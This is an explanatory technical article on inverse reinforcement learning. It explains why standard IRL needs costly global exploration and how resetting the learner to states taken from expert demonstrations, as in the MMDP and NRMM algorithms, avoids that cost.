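# Resetting to expert states to avoid global exploration in inverse reinforcement learning

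## Background: inverse reinforcement learning and its inner loop

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects a lot of it. IRL suits tasks where the reward is hard to write down but someone can demonstrate good behaviour, such as driving in traffic or walking a legged robot over rough ground. Economists and cognitive scientists often care about the recovered reward itself, while machine-learning researchers usually use IRL for imitation, to learn a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator.

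Most IRL algorithms require a lot of computation because they run reinforcement learning repeatedly. They estimate a reward, train a policy on it by reinforcement learning, compare the result with the demonstrations, correct the estimate and train again.

### A robot in a maze

A robot moves through a maze of square cells. Its *state* s is the cell it stands in. The number of *actions* |A| is 4 (up, down, left, right). One attempt at the maze is an *episode*, and the number of time steps in an episode is the *horizon* H, here 20. Every episode starts at the entrance, and a robot that reaches the exit stays there until the episode ends.

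A *policy* π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action; it may differ from one time step to the next. A *reward* is a function that assigns a number, here between −1 and 1, to each pair of state and action. The true reward r in this maze is 1 for every step at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The *value* of a policy π under a reward f is the total it collects in an episode, on average:

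J(π, f) = E[ f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … + f(s_H, a_H) ]

The reward appears as a second argument because IRL scores the same policy under many candidate rewards.

An expert with policy π_E knows a twelve-move route to the exit. The expert stands on twelve different cells at steps 1 to 12 and at the exit from step 13 to step 20, so J(π_E, r) = 8. *Demonstrations* record the states and actions in such episodes, but not the rewards. Counting the visits in them estimates the *expert state distribution*, which is how often the expert is in each state at each time step. If seven of ten demonstrations pass through one cell at step 5 and three take a detour through another, the estimate for step 5 is 0.7 for the first cell and 0.3 for the second.

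### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy by supervised learning without interacting with the environment. Each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action is its label. The usual loss is the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs.

Behavioral cloning trains only on the expert's states, so one wrong turn can put the robot in a cell for which it has no example. Its choices there are little better than guesses, more mistakes follow, and in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the horizon H. In the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat this mismatch between training states and encountered states as one of the main obstacles to deploying cloned policies. However, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points to recent theory that identifies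 settings in which guarantees for learning from recordings alone do not worsen with the horizon.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to learn a reward that captures what the expert is pursuing. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from cloning the expert's policy, using a robot that learns to cross a city from example routes. A cloned policy reproduces the expert's turn at a particular junction and may fail at a junction the expert never passed. A learned reward might favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also makes sense on new streets. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes two further advantages of IRL. If the class of possible rewards is small, the learner only has to search among policies that are nearly optimal for some reward in that class. The learner also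 acts in the environment during training, so it meets the consequences of its own mistakes before deployment.

### Imitation as a two-player game

An obvious first attempt is to look for a reward under which the expert is optimal. That condition is too weak. A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies it, as Swamy, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, a set of lecture notes, observe, because every policy is optimal under a constant. The stronger requirement compares the expert with the learner:

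min over π in Π, max over f in F, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

Here Π is the set of policies the learner can represent and F is the *reward class*, the set of candidate rewards. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) used this form to analyse many imitation algorithms together. The form describes a zero-sum game in which the policy player selects π to make the gap small and the reward player selects f to make it large. Both players are optimisation procedures, and in practice the reward player is usually a neural network, the *discriminator*, trained to score expert behaviour above learner behaviour.

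If the true reward r lies in F, the gap under r cannot exceed the largest gap over F, so a learner that makes the largest gap small performs nearly as well as the expert on the real task, without identifying r. If the expert is also *realizable*, meaning that π_E lies in Π, a gap of zero is achievable. Both conditions can fail. The condition on F is milder than it looks, because the designer only needs to list the criteria that might matter (for a car, the distance to other vehicles, the position in the lane, the speed), not their relative weights. But if F leaves out something the expert cares about, the guarantee does not cover it.

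A solution of the game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The algorithms approach an equilibrium over repeated rounds.

### One round of the two loops

Suppose the reward class for the maze contains every function that gives each cell a number between −1 and 1. Let the first candidate, f₁, be 1 on every cell of the expert's route, including the exit, and 0 elsewhere.

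The *inner loop* trains the policy under f₁. In each of many episodes, the robot starts at the entrance and acts for 20 steps, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy using the rewards that f₁ assigns. The algorithm may well find a policy that moves the robot back and forth between the entrance cell and the next one. This policy earns 20, which is the most that any policy can earn under f₁ and the same as the expert earns. Training has therefore succeeded by the standard of f₁, even though the robot never gets past the second cell.

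The *outer loop* updates the reward by comparing how often the robot and the expert visited each cell. The robot spent ten steps on each of the first two cells. The expert spent one step on each of them, one on each of the other ten cells of the route, and eight at the exit. So the new candidate reward, f₂, is −1 on the first two cells and 1 on the rest of the route. Under f₂ the expert scores 16 and the robot −20, a gap of 36. The inner loop then starts again with f₂ as its reward, and the procedure runs for N outer rounds.

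A *best response* is the choice that does best against the other player's current choice. The reward f₂ is a best response to the shuttling policy, since no function in the class gives a gap above 36. The policy player finds a best response by solving the reinforcement learning problem for the current reward.

If both players always give best responses, the game can cycle. One best response to f₂ is to walk two cells further and shuttle there, which scores 16, again the same as the expert. The next reward, f₃, penalises the third and fourth cells. The robot and the expert now both visit each of the first two cells once, so the reward player loses nothing by setting the rewards there back to 1. The best response to f₃ is then to shuttle on the first two cells, where the robot began.

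A *no-regret update* prevents this by taking the history into account. Regret is a player's total loss over the N rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. An update rule is no-regret if regret divided by N shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the opponent does. One such rule responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, with a penalty on abrupt changes. In the maze, the average of f₁, f₂ and f₃ is 1/3 on the first four cells and 1 on the rest of the route, so a policy trained on the average moves past the fourth cell. Gradient steps are also a no-regret update for the reward player. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that their regret grows with the square root of N when rewards are bounded and linear in their parameters, so regret per round falls as 1/√N.

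### Dual and primal algorithms

It is enough for one player to use no-regret updates while the other gives best responses. That leaves two arrangements.

In the *dual* form, the reward player is no-regret and the policy player gives a best response. In each round i, the trained policy πᵢ scores at least as well as the expert under fᵢ, because π_E was among the policies available. The gap, meaning the expert's score minus the policy's, is therefore at most zero in each round and on average over N rounds. By the no-regret property, no fixed reward in F would have produced an average gap larger than this by more than the regret per round. So a policy drawn at random from π₁, …, π_N falls short of the expert by at most the regret per round, under every reward in F.

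The best-known dual algorithm, MaxEnt IRL, predates this account. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to address the ambiguity that many rewards explain the same demonstrations. It searches for behaviour that matches the expert's average features (in the maze, how often the expert visits each cell) and is otherwise as random as possible. Written as a constrained optimisation, the problem has one multiplier per feature, and these multipliers act as the weights of a reward. For fixed weights, a backward sweep over the time steps, from H to 1, computes the best policy, which gives every action a probability proportional to the exponential of its future value. Swamy and colleagues (2021) remark that the randomness is also useful in practice, because without it the policy in a dual algorithm tends to jump about as the reward changes,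 much as the robot did above, and only the average over rounds performs well.

In the *primal* form, the policy player is no-regret and the reward player gives a best response. The policy trains on the average of past rewards, and the new reward is whichever one best separates the expert from the current learner. The usual example is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They objected that earlier IRL took too much computation. They interpreted MaxEnt IRL as a form of dual ascent, an optimisation method that is efficient when the inner problem is easy, and noted that the inner problem in IRL is reinforcement learning. GAIL instead collects episodes with the current policy, takes one gradient step on a classifier that tells learner data from expert data, and takes one cautious policy step using the classifier's output as the training signal.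 GAIL fits the primal label only loosely, since neither player computes a full best response, and the 2025 lecture notes by Swamy and colleagues describe primal methods with a no-regret update for both players.

Ho and Ermon report that GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. GAIL needed fewer demonstrations than cloning, but it still needed about as much experience in the environment as it had taken to train the experts from the true reward.

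### Interactions and resets

An *interaction* is one step in the environment, and the number of interactions measures how much experience the learner needs. An episode in the maze takes 20 interactions, so if each inner loop runs 1,000 episodes and there are 50 outer rounds, the total is a million interactions. Each interaction takes computation in a simulator, while on a physical robot it takes time and wears the hardware.

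A *reset* places the environment in a chosen state before a rollout, the period of acting that follows. Every episodic task allows the ordinary reset, which returns the robot to the entrance. In a *resettable simulator*, a program can also place the robot in any cell at any time step, which theorists call generative model access. An *expert reset* places the environment in a state taken from the demonstrations. Standard IRL, in both its primal and dual forms, uses only the ordinary reset.

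### An easy problem turned into a hard one

A reduction solves one problem by repeatedly calling a solver for another, and it normally helps because the second problem is easier. Swamy and colleagues argued in 2023 that standard IRL instead reduces an easier problem to a harder one. Imitation should be easier because someone has already found and recorded a good solution, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover where the reward lies, which in the worst case takes a number of interactions exponential in H. Yet IRL solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every outer round, each time for a reward updated by the previous round. Exploration has remained a central concern in this line of work, and Swamy's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, names it as one of the two core obstacles to agents that learn from their own experience.

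In the maze, the demonstrations list cells along a good route, which should make the exit much quicker to find. But the standard algorithm uses them only in the outer loop, to score the robot's behaviour, and the robot still searches from the entrance.

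## What exploration costs, and why matching the expert avoids it

The robot's search from the entrance is an example of *global exploration*. When a learner has no information about where the reward is, it may have to visit every state to find it. The amount of exploration needed depends on the structure of the problem, and is greatest when the states form a tree.

### A tree with one rewarded leaf

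Suppose every episode starts at the root of a tree. Each action leads down a different branch, branches never rejoin, and after H actions the episode ends at a leaf. With |A| actions per step, there are |A|^H leaves. The reward class F contains one function for each leaf, equal to 1 at that leaf and 0 elsewhere. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and the true reward r is the function for the leftmost leaf, so the expert scores 1 and every other path scores 0. The policies in Π are deterministic, so each one follows a single path.

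Swamy and colleagues use this tree to prove that standard IRL, primal or dual, can need on the order of |A|^H interactions to return a policy that scores at least half as much as the expert. They adapt a construction from Kakade's 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, to a setting with many candidate rewards.

Only the expert's path earns a nonzero score under r, so a policy in Π must follow that path to get at least half of the expert's score.

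In a dual algorithm, the inner loop receives a reward f that is nonzero at only one leaf, and it observes f only at the leaves it reaches. An episode that ends at an unrewarded leaf rules out only that leaf. If the learner stops before finding the reward, while at least two leaves remain untried, it may choose the wrong one. In the worst case, it therefore has to try all the leaves but one.

In a primal algorithm, the policy trains on the average of past rewards, so several leaves may have nonzero reward, but this does not shorten the search. After three rounds, a leaf that the reward player chose once has reward 1/3, and a leaf it chose twice has reward 2/3. A learner that finds the leaf with reward 1/3 must still try the others to determine whether any has a higher reward.

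GAIL still has to search, even though it takes small policy steps instead of solving each problem completely. Swamy gives a short argument for this in the lecture slides *Efficient Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward player chooses the same f in every round, a no-regret learner's average score must approach that of the best fixed policy, which under f is the path to the rewarded leaf. So the learner still has to find the leaf, but over many rounds instead of one. Until it does, every episode scores 0 and no action looks better than any other.

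With |A| = 4 and H = 10, the tree has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Each attempt takes ten interactions, so a full search takes about 10.5 million interactions. A learner that tries the leaves in random order needs about half that on average. Each extra time step multiplies the number of leaves by four, so at H = 20 there are about 1.1 trillion.

The learner needs an exhaustive search even if the reward doesn't move. Once the reward player has put the reward on the expert's leaf, no other choice in this class separates the learner from the expert better, so one search can end the game. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about adversarial IRL in general, which faces a potentially hard exploration problem at least once, whether the method is primal, dual or a mixture. If the reward does move, the learner may have to search again in each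 of the N rounds.

The demonstrations give the learner one expert state at each of the ten levels. With four actions to choose between at each state, the learner has 40 options to search instead of 1,048,576. Swamy draws this comparison in the thesis but adds that a policy trained only on the expert's states has a looser performance guarantee.

### The expert does not have to be optimal

The inner loop searches the whole tree to find the best policy for the current reward. A smaller tree from Ren and colleagues shows why that is the wrong target. It has two actions at each of two steps, so it has four leaves, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. The expert always ends at leaf 1. Each candidate reward function assigns some reward to leaf 1 and a bonus to one of the other three leaves.

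Ren and colleagues intend the expert to be optimal under none of these reward functions, but in their wording leaf 1 and the bonus leaf both give a reward of 1, which would leave the expert tied for best. The example works if leaf 1 gives 1/4 and the bonus leaf gives 1. The expert then scores 1/4 under every candidate, while the best policy scores 1. Averaging the candidates does not make the expert optimal either, because at least one of the other leaves still gives 1/3 or more.

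Suppose the first reward puts the bonus at leaf 2. The best response goes to leaf 2 and scores 1. The reward player then moves the bonus to leaf 3, so that the expert beats this policy: the expert still scores 1/4, and the learner scores 0. The learner searches again and finds leaf 3, and the bonus moves to leaf 4. In the slides for their paper, Ren and colleagues call this adversarial whack-a-mole. The learner has to search repeatedly, and training is unstable because the policy that was best in one round scores 0 in the next.

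A learner that went to leaf 1 in every round would score 1/4 wherever the bonus was, exactly like the expert. The two would therefore be indistinguishable under every candidate reward, and the learner would never have had to search for a bonus.

A policy is *expert-competitive* under a reward if it does about as well as the expert, whether or not it is optimal. Finding such a policy requires only a *local search*, which improves the policy around a given set of states, here the ones in the demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the faster IRL algorithms as replacing the global search inside reinforcement learning with a local one, and the best response with an expert-competitive response.

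### Why expert-competitive is enough

The standard argument for dual algorithms uses the best response only once, to conclude that the policy πᵢ scores at least as well as the expert under fᵢ, so πᵢ does not have to be optimal. Ren and colleagues build a general theorem on this observation.

Over N outer rounds, the reward player chooses f₁, …, f_N and the policy player chooses π₁, …, π_N. Write gᵢ(f) for the amount by which the i-th policy falls short of the expert under a reward f:

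gᵢ(f) = J(π_E, f) − J(πᵢ, f)

The policy player's regret relative to the expert is the total shortfall under the rewards that the reward player actually chose:

Reg_π = g₁(f₁) + g₂(f₂) + … + g_N(f_N)

Reg_π compares the learner with the expert rather than with the best fixed policy, so it can be zero or negative even when none of the learner's policies was optimal.

The reward player's regret is the difference between the largest total that a single fixed reward would have produced and the total it achieved, divided by H so that its scale does not grow with the length of the episode:

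Reg_f = (1/H) · [ max over f in F of (g₁(f) + … + g_N(f)) − Reg_π ]

Finally, let π̄ be the policy that picks one of π₁, …, π_N at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. The theorem is:

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ Reg_π / N + H · Reg_f / N

The proof takes four steps.

1. The value of π̄ is the average of the values of the N policies. Its gap to the expert under the true reward is therefore (g₁(r) + … + g_N(r)) / N.
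2. The true reward r lies in F, so this average is at most the largest average that any f in F would give.
3. By the definition of Reg_f, the largest total over F equals Reg_π + H · Reg_f.
4. Dividing by N gives the right-hand side of the theorem.

Swamy remarks in the thesis that this proof was harder to come up with than it looks in hindsight.

For example, suppose that H = 10, the policy falls short of the expert by 0.2 per round on average, and Reg_f equals √N. After 400 rounds, the reward player's term is 10 × 20/400 = 0.5, so the final gap is at most 0.7. After 10,000 rounds, that term drops to 0.1 and the bound to 0.3. More rounds cannot push the bound below 0.2, the policy player's own shortfall, so getting a better policy at that point requires improving the inner loop.

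The four steps don't depend on how the policy player found its policies, so the theorem covers any training method with a small Reg_π. Some of these methods start training episodes from the expert's states, and others train on expert and learner data together.

The proof depends on r being in F. It does not assume that the expert is realizable, but realizability matters for making Reg_π small, since a learner that cannot do what the expert does may fall short in every round. The theorem also assumes that J(π_E, f) is known, whereas in practice it must be estimated from a limited number of demonstrations. The theorem concerns only the policy's performance, not how closely any of the fᵢ resembles r.

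### Every round, or only on average

The 2023 paper by Swamy and colleagues contained a version of this reduction with a stricter condition. It required the inner loop to be expert-competitive for every reward in F, with a shortfall of at most εH², where ε measures the training error. If δ is the reward player's average regret, the final gap is at most δH + εH². The 2024 theorem limits only the sum of the shortfalls across rounds. A method that meets the 2023 condition also meets the 2024 one, with Reg_π at most N · εH², but the converse is false.

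Suppose that over 100 rounds, the learner falls short of the expert by 5 in each of the first ten and matches the expert in the other ninety. A bound that holds in every round can be no lower than 5, while the average shortfall is 0.5. In an average, rounds in which the learner beats the expert also offset rounds in which it falls short. Ren and colleagues needed the weaker, average-based condition for their algorithm that learns a model of the environment, because the methods it builds on guarantee only that the learner competes with the expert on average.

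An average guarantee applies to the random mixture π̄, not to each of the N policies. At least one of them must do as well as the mixture under r, but the theorem does not identify which one, and it need not be the last. Ren and colleagues' algorithms return the policy that does best on validation data.

In an early draft, Swamy and colleagues mistakenly concluded that expert resets could not work in a dual algorithm. The mistake is understandable, because local search competes only with policies that visit states similar to the expert's, and the best policy for an adversarially chosen reward may visit entirely different states. In the four-leaf tree, a learner that searches only around the path to leaf 1 may never find the bonus at leaf 4. It then has no best response, and the usual proof that the game approaches an equilibrium seems to fail.

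The later version of the paper corrects this. The learner only needs to do as well as the expert, and the expert does not collect the bonus at leaf 4, so the learner does not need it either. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the error in a footnote, but the introduction to the same version still lists the incorrect negative result among the paper's contributions.

### When exploration is cheap

The exponential lower bound shows that standard IRL can be extremely expensive, but many tasks look nothing like the tree.

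In the maze, 20 steps with four actions also allow about 1.1 trillion action sequences, but most of them lead to the same few cells, and the learner only has to find out what each action does in each cell. In *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Brunskill derive upper and lower bounds on the experience required. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the accuracy required, the upper bound grows as |S|²|A|H² and the lower bound as |S||A|H², where |S| is the number of states. Both are polynomial in |S|, |A| and H. This is consistent with the tree result because the number of states in the tree is exponential in H. With |A| = 4 and H = 10, the learner can face a decision at 349,525 different states.

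A long horizon alone therefore does not make exploration require a great many episodes. In 2020 Kakade and co-authors refuted a conjecture that, in problems with a finite table of states, the number of episodes needed must grow polynomially with the horizon. They measured a policy's value by its total reward scaled to the length of the episode. Exploration takes many episodes when there are a great many distinct states and nothing guides the learner between them. Robots can face this problem because joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so no finite table can list them. But nearby robot states usually behave alike, and a neural network can exploit that similarity, which is absent in the tree. Neither the exponential bound nor the polynomial ones predict how many episodes a particular robot will need.

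Exploration also matters less when a fast planner can replace trial and error. Swamy and colleagues mention highly optimised planners and methods that compute a controller directly. A route planner with a road map, for example, can calculate the best route for each new candidate reward without any driving. This removes the interactions from the inner loop, but the computation may still be large. Ren and colleagues point out that computing the optimal policy can take work exponential in H even in a learned model of the environment, where trying an action requires no real interaction.

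Dense rewards help too. Suppose the large tree gave a reward of 0.1 for each step along the expert's path instead of 1 at the end. The learner could try the four actions at the root, keep the one that earns a reward, and repeat this at each later level. It would reach the expert's leaf within 40 episodes, or 400 interactions. A discriminator usually scores every step, so it may provide this kind of guidance in practice.

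*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses 10,000 expert demonstrations to learn a reward for each step a language model agent takes, a method it calls InversePRM. After two iterations, the agent scored 86.6%, close to the expert's 91.0%. It beat an agent trained only on final outcomes, even though that agent had 70,000 rollouts. The paper attributes the difference to exploration, since the outcome-trained agent had to discover good actions by trial and error. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much the per-step rewards helped by themselves, because only the InversePRM agent had any information from the expert.

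Dense rewards can also mislead, as the first candidate reward in the maze did when it led the robot to shuttle between two cells. A discriminator learns to recognise expert behaviour from the states the expert visited, so its scores may carry little information about which way to go when the learner is far from those states. A learner that needs guidance tends to be far from them.

### Signs that a run is paying for exploration

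As evidence that the problem extends beyond constructed trees, Ren and colleagues plot the expert's score minus the learner's under the current discriminator for a primal algorithm over the first 100,000 interactions. This difference is gᵢ(fᵢ) in the notation above, so the plot shows the individual terms of Reg_π. They report that the learner improved slowly on each reward while the reward player kept changing it, which widened the gap.

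This shows a learner failing to keep up, but it is far from showing that exploration takes exponentially many interactions. An untrained discriminator scores the expert and the learner about equally, so the gap starts near zero and has to rise as the discriminator improves, even in an easy task. The window is also only 100,000 interactions, or 100 full episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps, whereas Ren and colleagues ran the model-free algorithms in their main locomotion comparison for a million interactions. The gap ordinarily rises early and then closes in adversarial training, so it would be more worrying if it stayed high for the rest of the run.

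The gap between the expert's and learner's scores is easy to log in any IRL system. The learner's score should come from new episodes that begin at the task's normal start. The discriminator's outputs also need a fixed scale, because doubling them all would double the gap without any change in behaviour.

If the gap stays high, the next step is to freeze the reward and let the inner loop continue. If the gap then closes, the learner can find the reward, but the reward was changing too quickly. Smaller reward updates or longer inner loops may fix that. If the learner's score stays flat under a frozen reward, it helps to compare the states the learner visits with the expert state distribution at each time step. A robot that never reaches any cell from the second half of the expert's route cannot learn the rewards there, so exploration is the likely bottleneck. If the robot reaches those cells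 regularly and still scores badly, the problem is more likely its optimiser or its policy class.

A small gap can also be misleading, because a weak discriminator may miss obvious differences. A simple check is to train a new discriminator from scratch on the finished policy's episodes.

A score of zero on the real task is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues tested several interactive baselines in a large maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, and all of them scored zero. One of those baselines used expert resets, so the distance from the start to the goal cannot have been the only obstacle.

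If the simulator allows it, the most direct test is to keep the reward frozen and start some training episodes partway along a demonstration. If the learner soon matches the expert from those states but makes no progress from the normal start, the run has been spending its training time searching for a way to reach them.

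## Training the learner from the expert's states

Starting some episodes partway along a demonstration is the main step in two IRL algorithms that Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2023, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP) and No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM). A *moment* is a quantity that might be part of the reward, such as the time spent at the exit of a maze, and the algorithms train the learner to match the expert's average for it. MMDP trains a separate policy for each time step, while NRMM trains one policy for all of them. Both need a resettable simulator and adapt older reinforcement learning algorithms that assume a known reward.

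### Ancestors with a known reward

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A learner that acts at random from the far end takes about 10¹⁵ steps to get there. They therefore give the learner a *restart distribution* μ, a fixed distribution over states from which it can begin an episode. Their algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, repeats four steps:

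1. Run episodes from μ under the current policy π, and estimate the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much more reward it leads to than π's usual behaviour in the same state.
2. Fit a policy π′ that mostly chooses actions with a high advantage.
3. Stop if the average advantage of π′ is close to zero.
4. Otherwise, replace π with a mixture that follows π′ with a small probability α at each step and π the rest of the time.

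The mixture makes each update conservative, which matters because π′ may choose badly in a few states and a complete switch could take the learner into those states more often. Kakade and Langford derive a value of α small enough that, with high probability, every update improves the average value from μ. This α can be very small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10%, and both the error tolerance ε and the estimated advantage are 0.1, then α is about 0.0017. The algorithm stops after at most 72/ε² fits, or 7,200 in this example.

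The quality of the final policy depends on μ, although the limit on the number of fits does not. The guarantee depends on the largest ratio, over all states, between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often episodes start there under μ. If an optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state where only 1% of episodes start, the largest ratio is at least 10. If no episodes start there, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no bound. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. Demonstrations similarly show where the expert tends to go.

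Conservative policy iteration is hard to combine with neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the algorithm still lacked a variant that uses function approximation and keeps the guarantee of improvement at each update. MMDP and NRMM build on two later algorithms.

*Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) avoids mixing policies by training one for each time step, starting with the last. For each step, the algorithm, PSDP, takes as input a distribution over states that roughly describes where a good policy would be at that time. At the last step, H, only one action remains, so PSDP chooses the policy π_H that earns the most immediate reward on states from that step's distribution. At step H − 1, it chooses the policy that earns the most over two steps, given that π_H will choose the second action. It continues back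 to step 1 and never changes a policy it has already trained.

Each stage is a supervised learning problem. In a task with two actions, Bagnell and colleagues try both from each sampled state, follow the trained policies to the end of the episode, and label the state with the action that earned more reward. They weight each example by the difference in reward, so mistakes count more in states where the choice matters more. The number of samples needed grows with the complexity of the policy class, with H and with 1/ε, but not with the number of states.

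PSDP also has a performance guarantee. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each policy's value, divided by H, is within ε of the best available at its stage. Then PSDP's average reward per step is at most Hε + Hd below that of any reference policy in the class, where d is the average distance between the supplied distributions and those of the states the reference policy visits. If the supplied distributions are exactly the expert's, d is zero when the expert is the reference. Even a small mismatch can make the guarantee uninformative. With H = 10 and d = 0.1, for example, Hd is 1, the largest possible average reward.

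A rough match can still work well in practice. To train a two-legged robot to walk along a bar, Bagnell and colleagues used states from the trajectories of a simpler policy search. Running PSDP on those states produced a controller with 31% lower cost per step than the simpler search's policy.

H separate policies are a burden when the horizon is long. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) instead train a single policy with *No-Regret Policy Iteration* (NRPI). NRPI draws a random time t, starts from a state that a good policy might reach at that time, takes one exploratory action and follows the current policy to the end. The total reward is an estimate of that action's value. After each batch of estimates, NRPI uses a no-regret rule to update the policy on all the estimates collected so far.

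Ross and Bagnell argue that training on the history prevents the oscillations that can occur when each policy learns only from its predecessor's data, because every new policy has to do well across many states. Their guarantee has much the same form as PSDP's, with average regret in place of ε.

### MMDP: one policy per step, from last to first

MMDP is PSDP with a reward player in place of the known reward. Write ρ_t for the expert state distribution at step t. For a candidate reward f, let Q_f(s, a) be the total that the learner collects under f from step t to step H if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policies it has already trained. At each step t, the two players solve a small game:

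min over π in Π, max over f in F, of (1/H) · E[ Q_f(s, a_E) − Q_f(s, a) ]

Here, s comes from ρ_t, a_E is the expert's action in s, and a is an action from π. The learner's later policies finish the episode in both terms, so the terms differ only in the action at step t.

The procedure runs through the time steps from t = H down to t = 1. At each one:

1. Pick a demonstration at random and reset the simulator to its state at step t.
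2. Take an action uniformly at random.
3. Follow π_{t+1}, …, π_H to the end of the episode, and store every state and action from step t onwards.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are M stored rollouts.
5. Solve the game approximately on the stored rollouts, and keep the resulting policy as π_t.

The last of these steps needs no further interaction. To evaluate a policy π on rollouts that began with random actions, the program multiplies each rollout's total by |A| · π(a|s), which is called *importance weighting*. For a deterministic policy, the program uses only the rollouts that began with the policy's choice and counts each one |A| times. It computes the expert's term the same way, with the demonstrated action in place of π's. The program can then alternate between gradient steps on the discriminator and on the policy.

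The tree with four actions, ten steps and a reward of 1 on the expert's leaf shows how much searching this saves. To keep the arithmetic simple, we hold the reward fixed and have the learner try each action once instead of choosing at random. MMDP first resets to the expert's state at step 10, one move above the leaf. Only the leftmost action earns the reward, so π₁₀ goes left there. MMDP then resets to the expert's state at step 9 and tries the four actions, each followed by π₁₀. Going left leads to the state where π₁₀ earns the reward. The other three actions lead to parts of the tree with no reward, so π₉ also goes left.

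After ten stages, the learner has run 40 partial episodes, four from each step. Those from step 10 take one interaction each, those from step 9 take two, and those from step 1 take ten. The total is 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 interactions, compared with about 10.5 million to try every leaf from the root. If the learner instead picks actions at random, 19 tries at each of the ten states take 1,045 interactions in total, with a less than 5% chance of missing the leftmost action at one or more states.

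The reduction in exploration depends on training the policies backwards, from the last move to the first. An untrained learner that goes left at the root still needs nine more correct moves before it receives any reward. By the time MMDP trains the policy for the root, it has already trained the policies that make those nine moves.

This is the primal form of MMDP. Each time step has its own game and therefore its own reward, and training ends after H stages. The dual form puts PSDP inside the usual outer loop. In each of N rounds, PSDP trains all H policies from the expert's states against a single reward for the whole episode. The dual form returns a random mixture of the N policy sequences.

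The dual form needs N full backward passes instead of one, but it is easier to add to existing IRL code. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* points out that in practice a standard algorithm such as Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a policy and a value function together, can replace PSDP in the inner loop. The main change to the code is then the state each training episode starts from.

### NRMM: one policy for every step

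NRMM combines NRPI with a reward player. It begins with any policy and an empty dataset, and each of its N rounds has four steps:

1. Draw a time t uniformly from 1 to H, reset to a demonstrated state from that time, take one action at random, and follow the current policy to the end. Do this M times.
2. Run the current policy for a few complete episodes from the normal start, and train the discriminator f to score the demonstrations above these episodes.
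3. For each rollout from step 1, add up f from step t to step H. Store this total with the state and the random action that began the rollout.
4. Update the policy on everything stored since the first round, so that it favours actions with high totals. A bonus for randomness keeps it from changing abruptly.

At the end, NRMM returns the policy that does best on validation data.

In the primal form, each old total keeps the scores from the discriminator of its own round. Training on all the totals therefore resembles training on the average of past rewards, which is the no-regret update from standard primal IRL. In its experiments, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* instead relabels old data with the current discriminator, because Ren and colleagues had found that this improved performance. The NRMM proofs are for the version that keeps the old scores.

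Swamy and colleagues describe primal NRMM as essentially GAIL with expert resets. They also give a variant in which the discriminator separates the expert from all past policies combined, so both players use no-regret updates. The dual form holds the reward fixed while NRPI runs through many updates, then changes the reward.

| Algorithm | When the reward changes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MMDP, primal | At each of the H time steps | One policy per time step |
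| MMDP, dual | After each full backward pass | Mixture of N policy sequences |
| NRMM, primal | After each batch of M rollouts | Single policy, chosen by validation |
| NRMM, dual | After each full run of NRPI | Mixture of N policies |

### Why the discriminator needs whole episodes

NRMM could skip the complete episodes in step 2 by training the discriminator on the rollouts it already collects starting at the expert's states, but Swamy and colleagues show that this makes the discriminator's training signal noisier.

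The discriminator needs an estimate of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f), and there are two ways to get one. The first uses whole episodes. It subtracts f on one of the learner's episodes from f on a demonstration at each time step, then adds up the differences.

The other way uses *suffixes*, the parts of an episode from a reset onwards. For each t, the program resets to an expert state, plays the expert's action and lets the learner finish. It then resets to an expert state again, lets the learner play from there, and subtracts the second total from the first. Each difference measures the effect of the expert taking one more step before the learner takes over. The sum of the differences over all t gives the same answer, on average, as whole episodes.

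The suffix estimate is noisier because rewards near the end of the episode appear in almost every suffix, so the sum counts their noise many times. Suppose f has variance σ² at each step and H = 10. If the steps are independent, the whole-episode estimate has variance 2Hσ² = 20σ², and the suffix estimate has variance of roughly H²σ² = 100σ². If instead the reward at one step determines the reward at every other step, the variances are 20σ² and 770σ².

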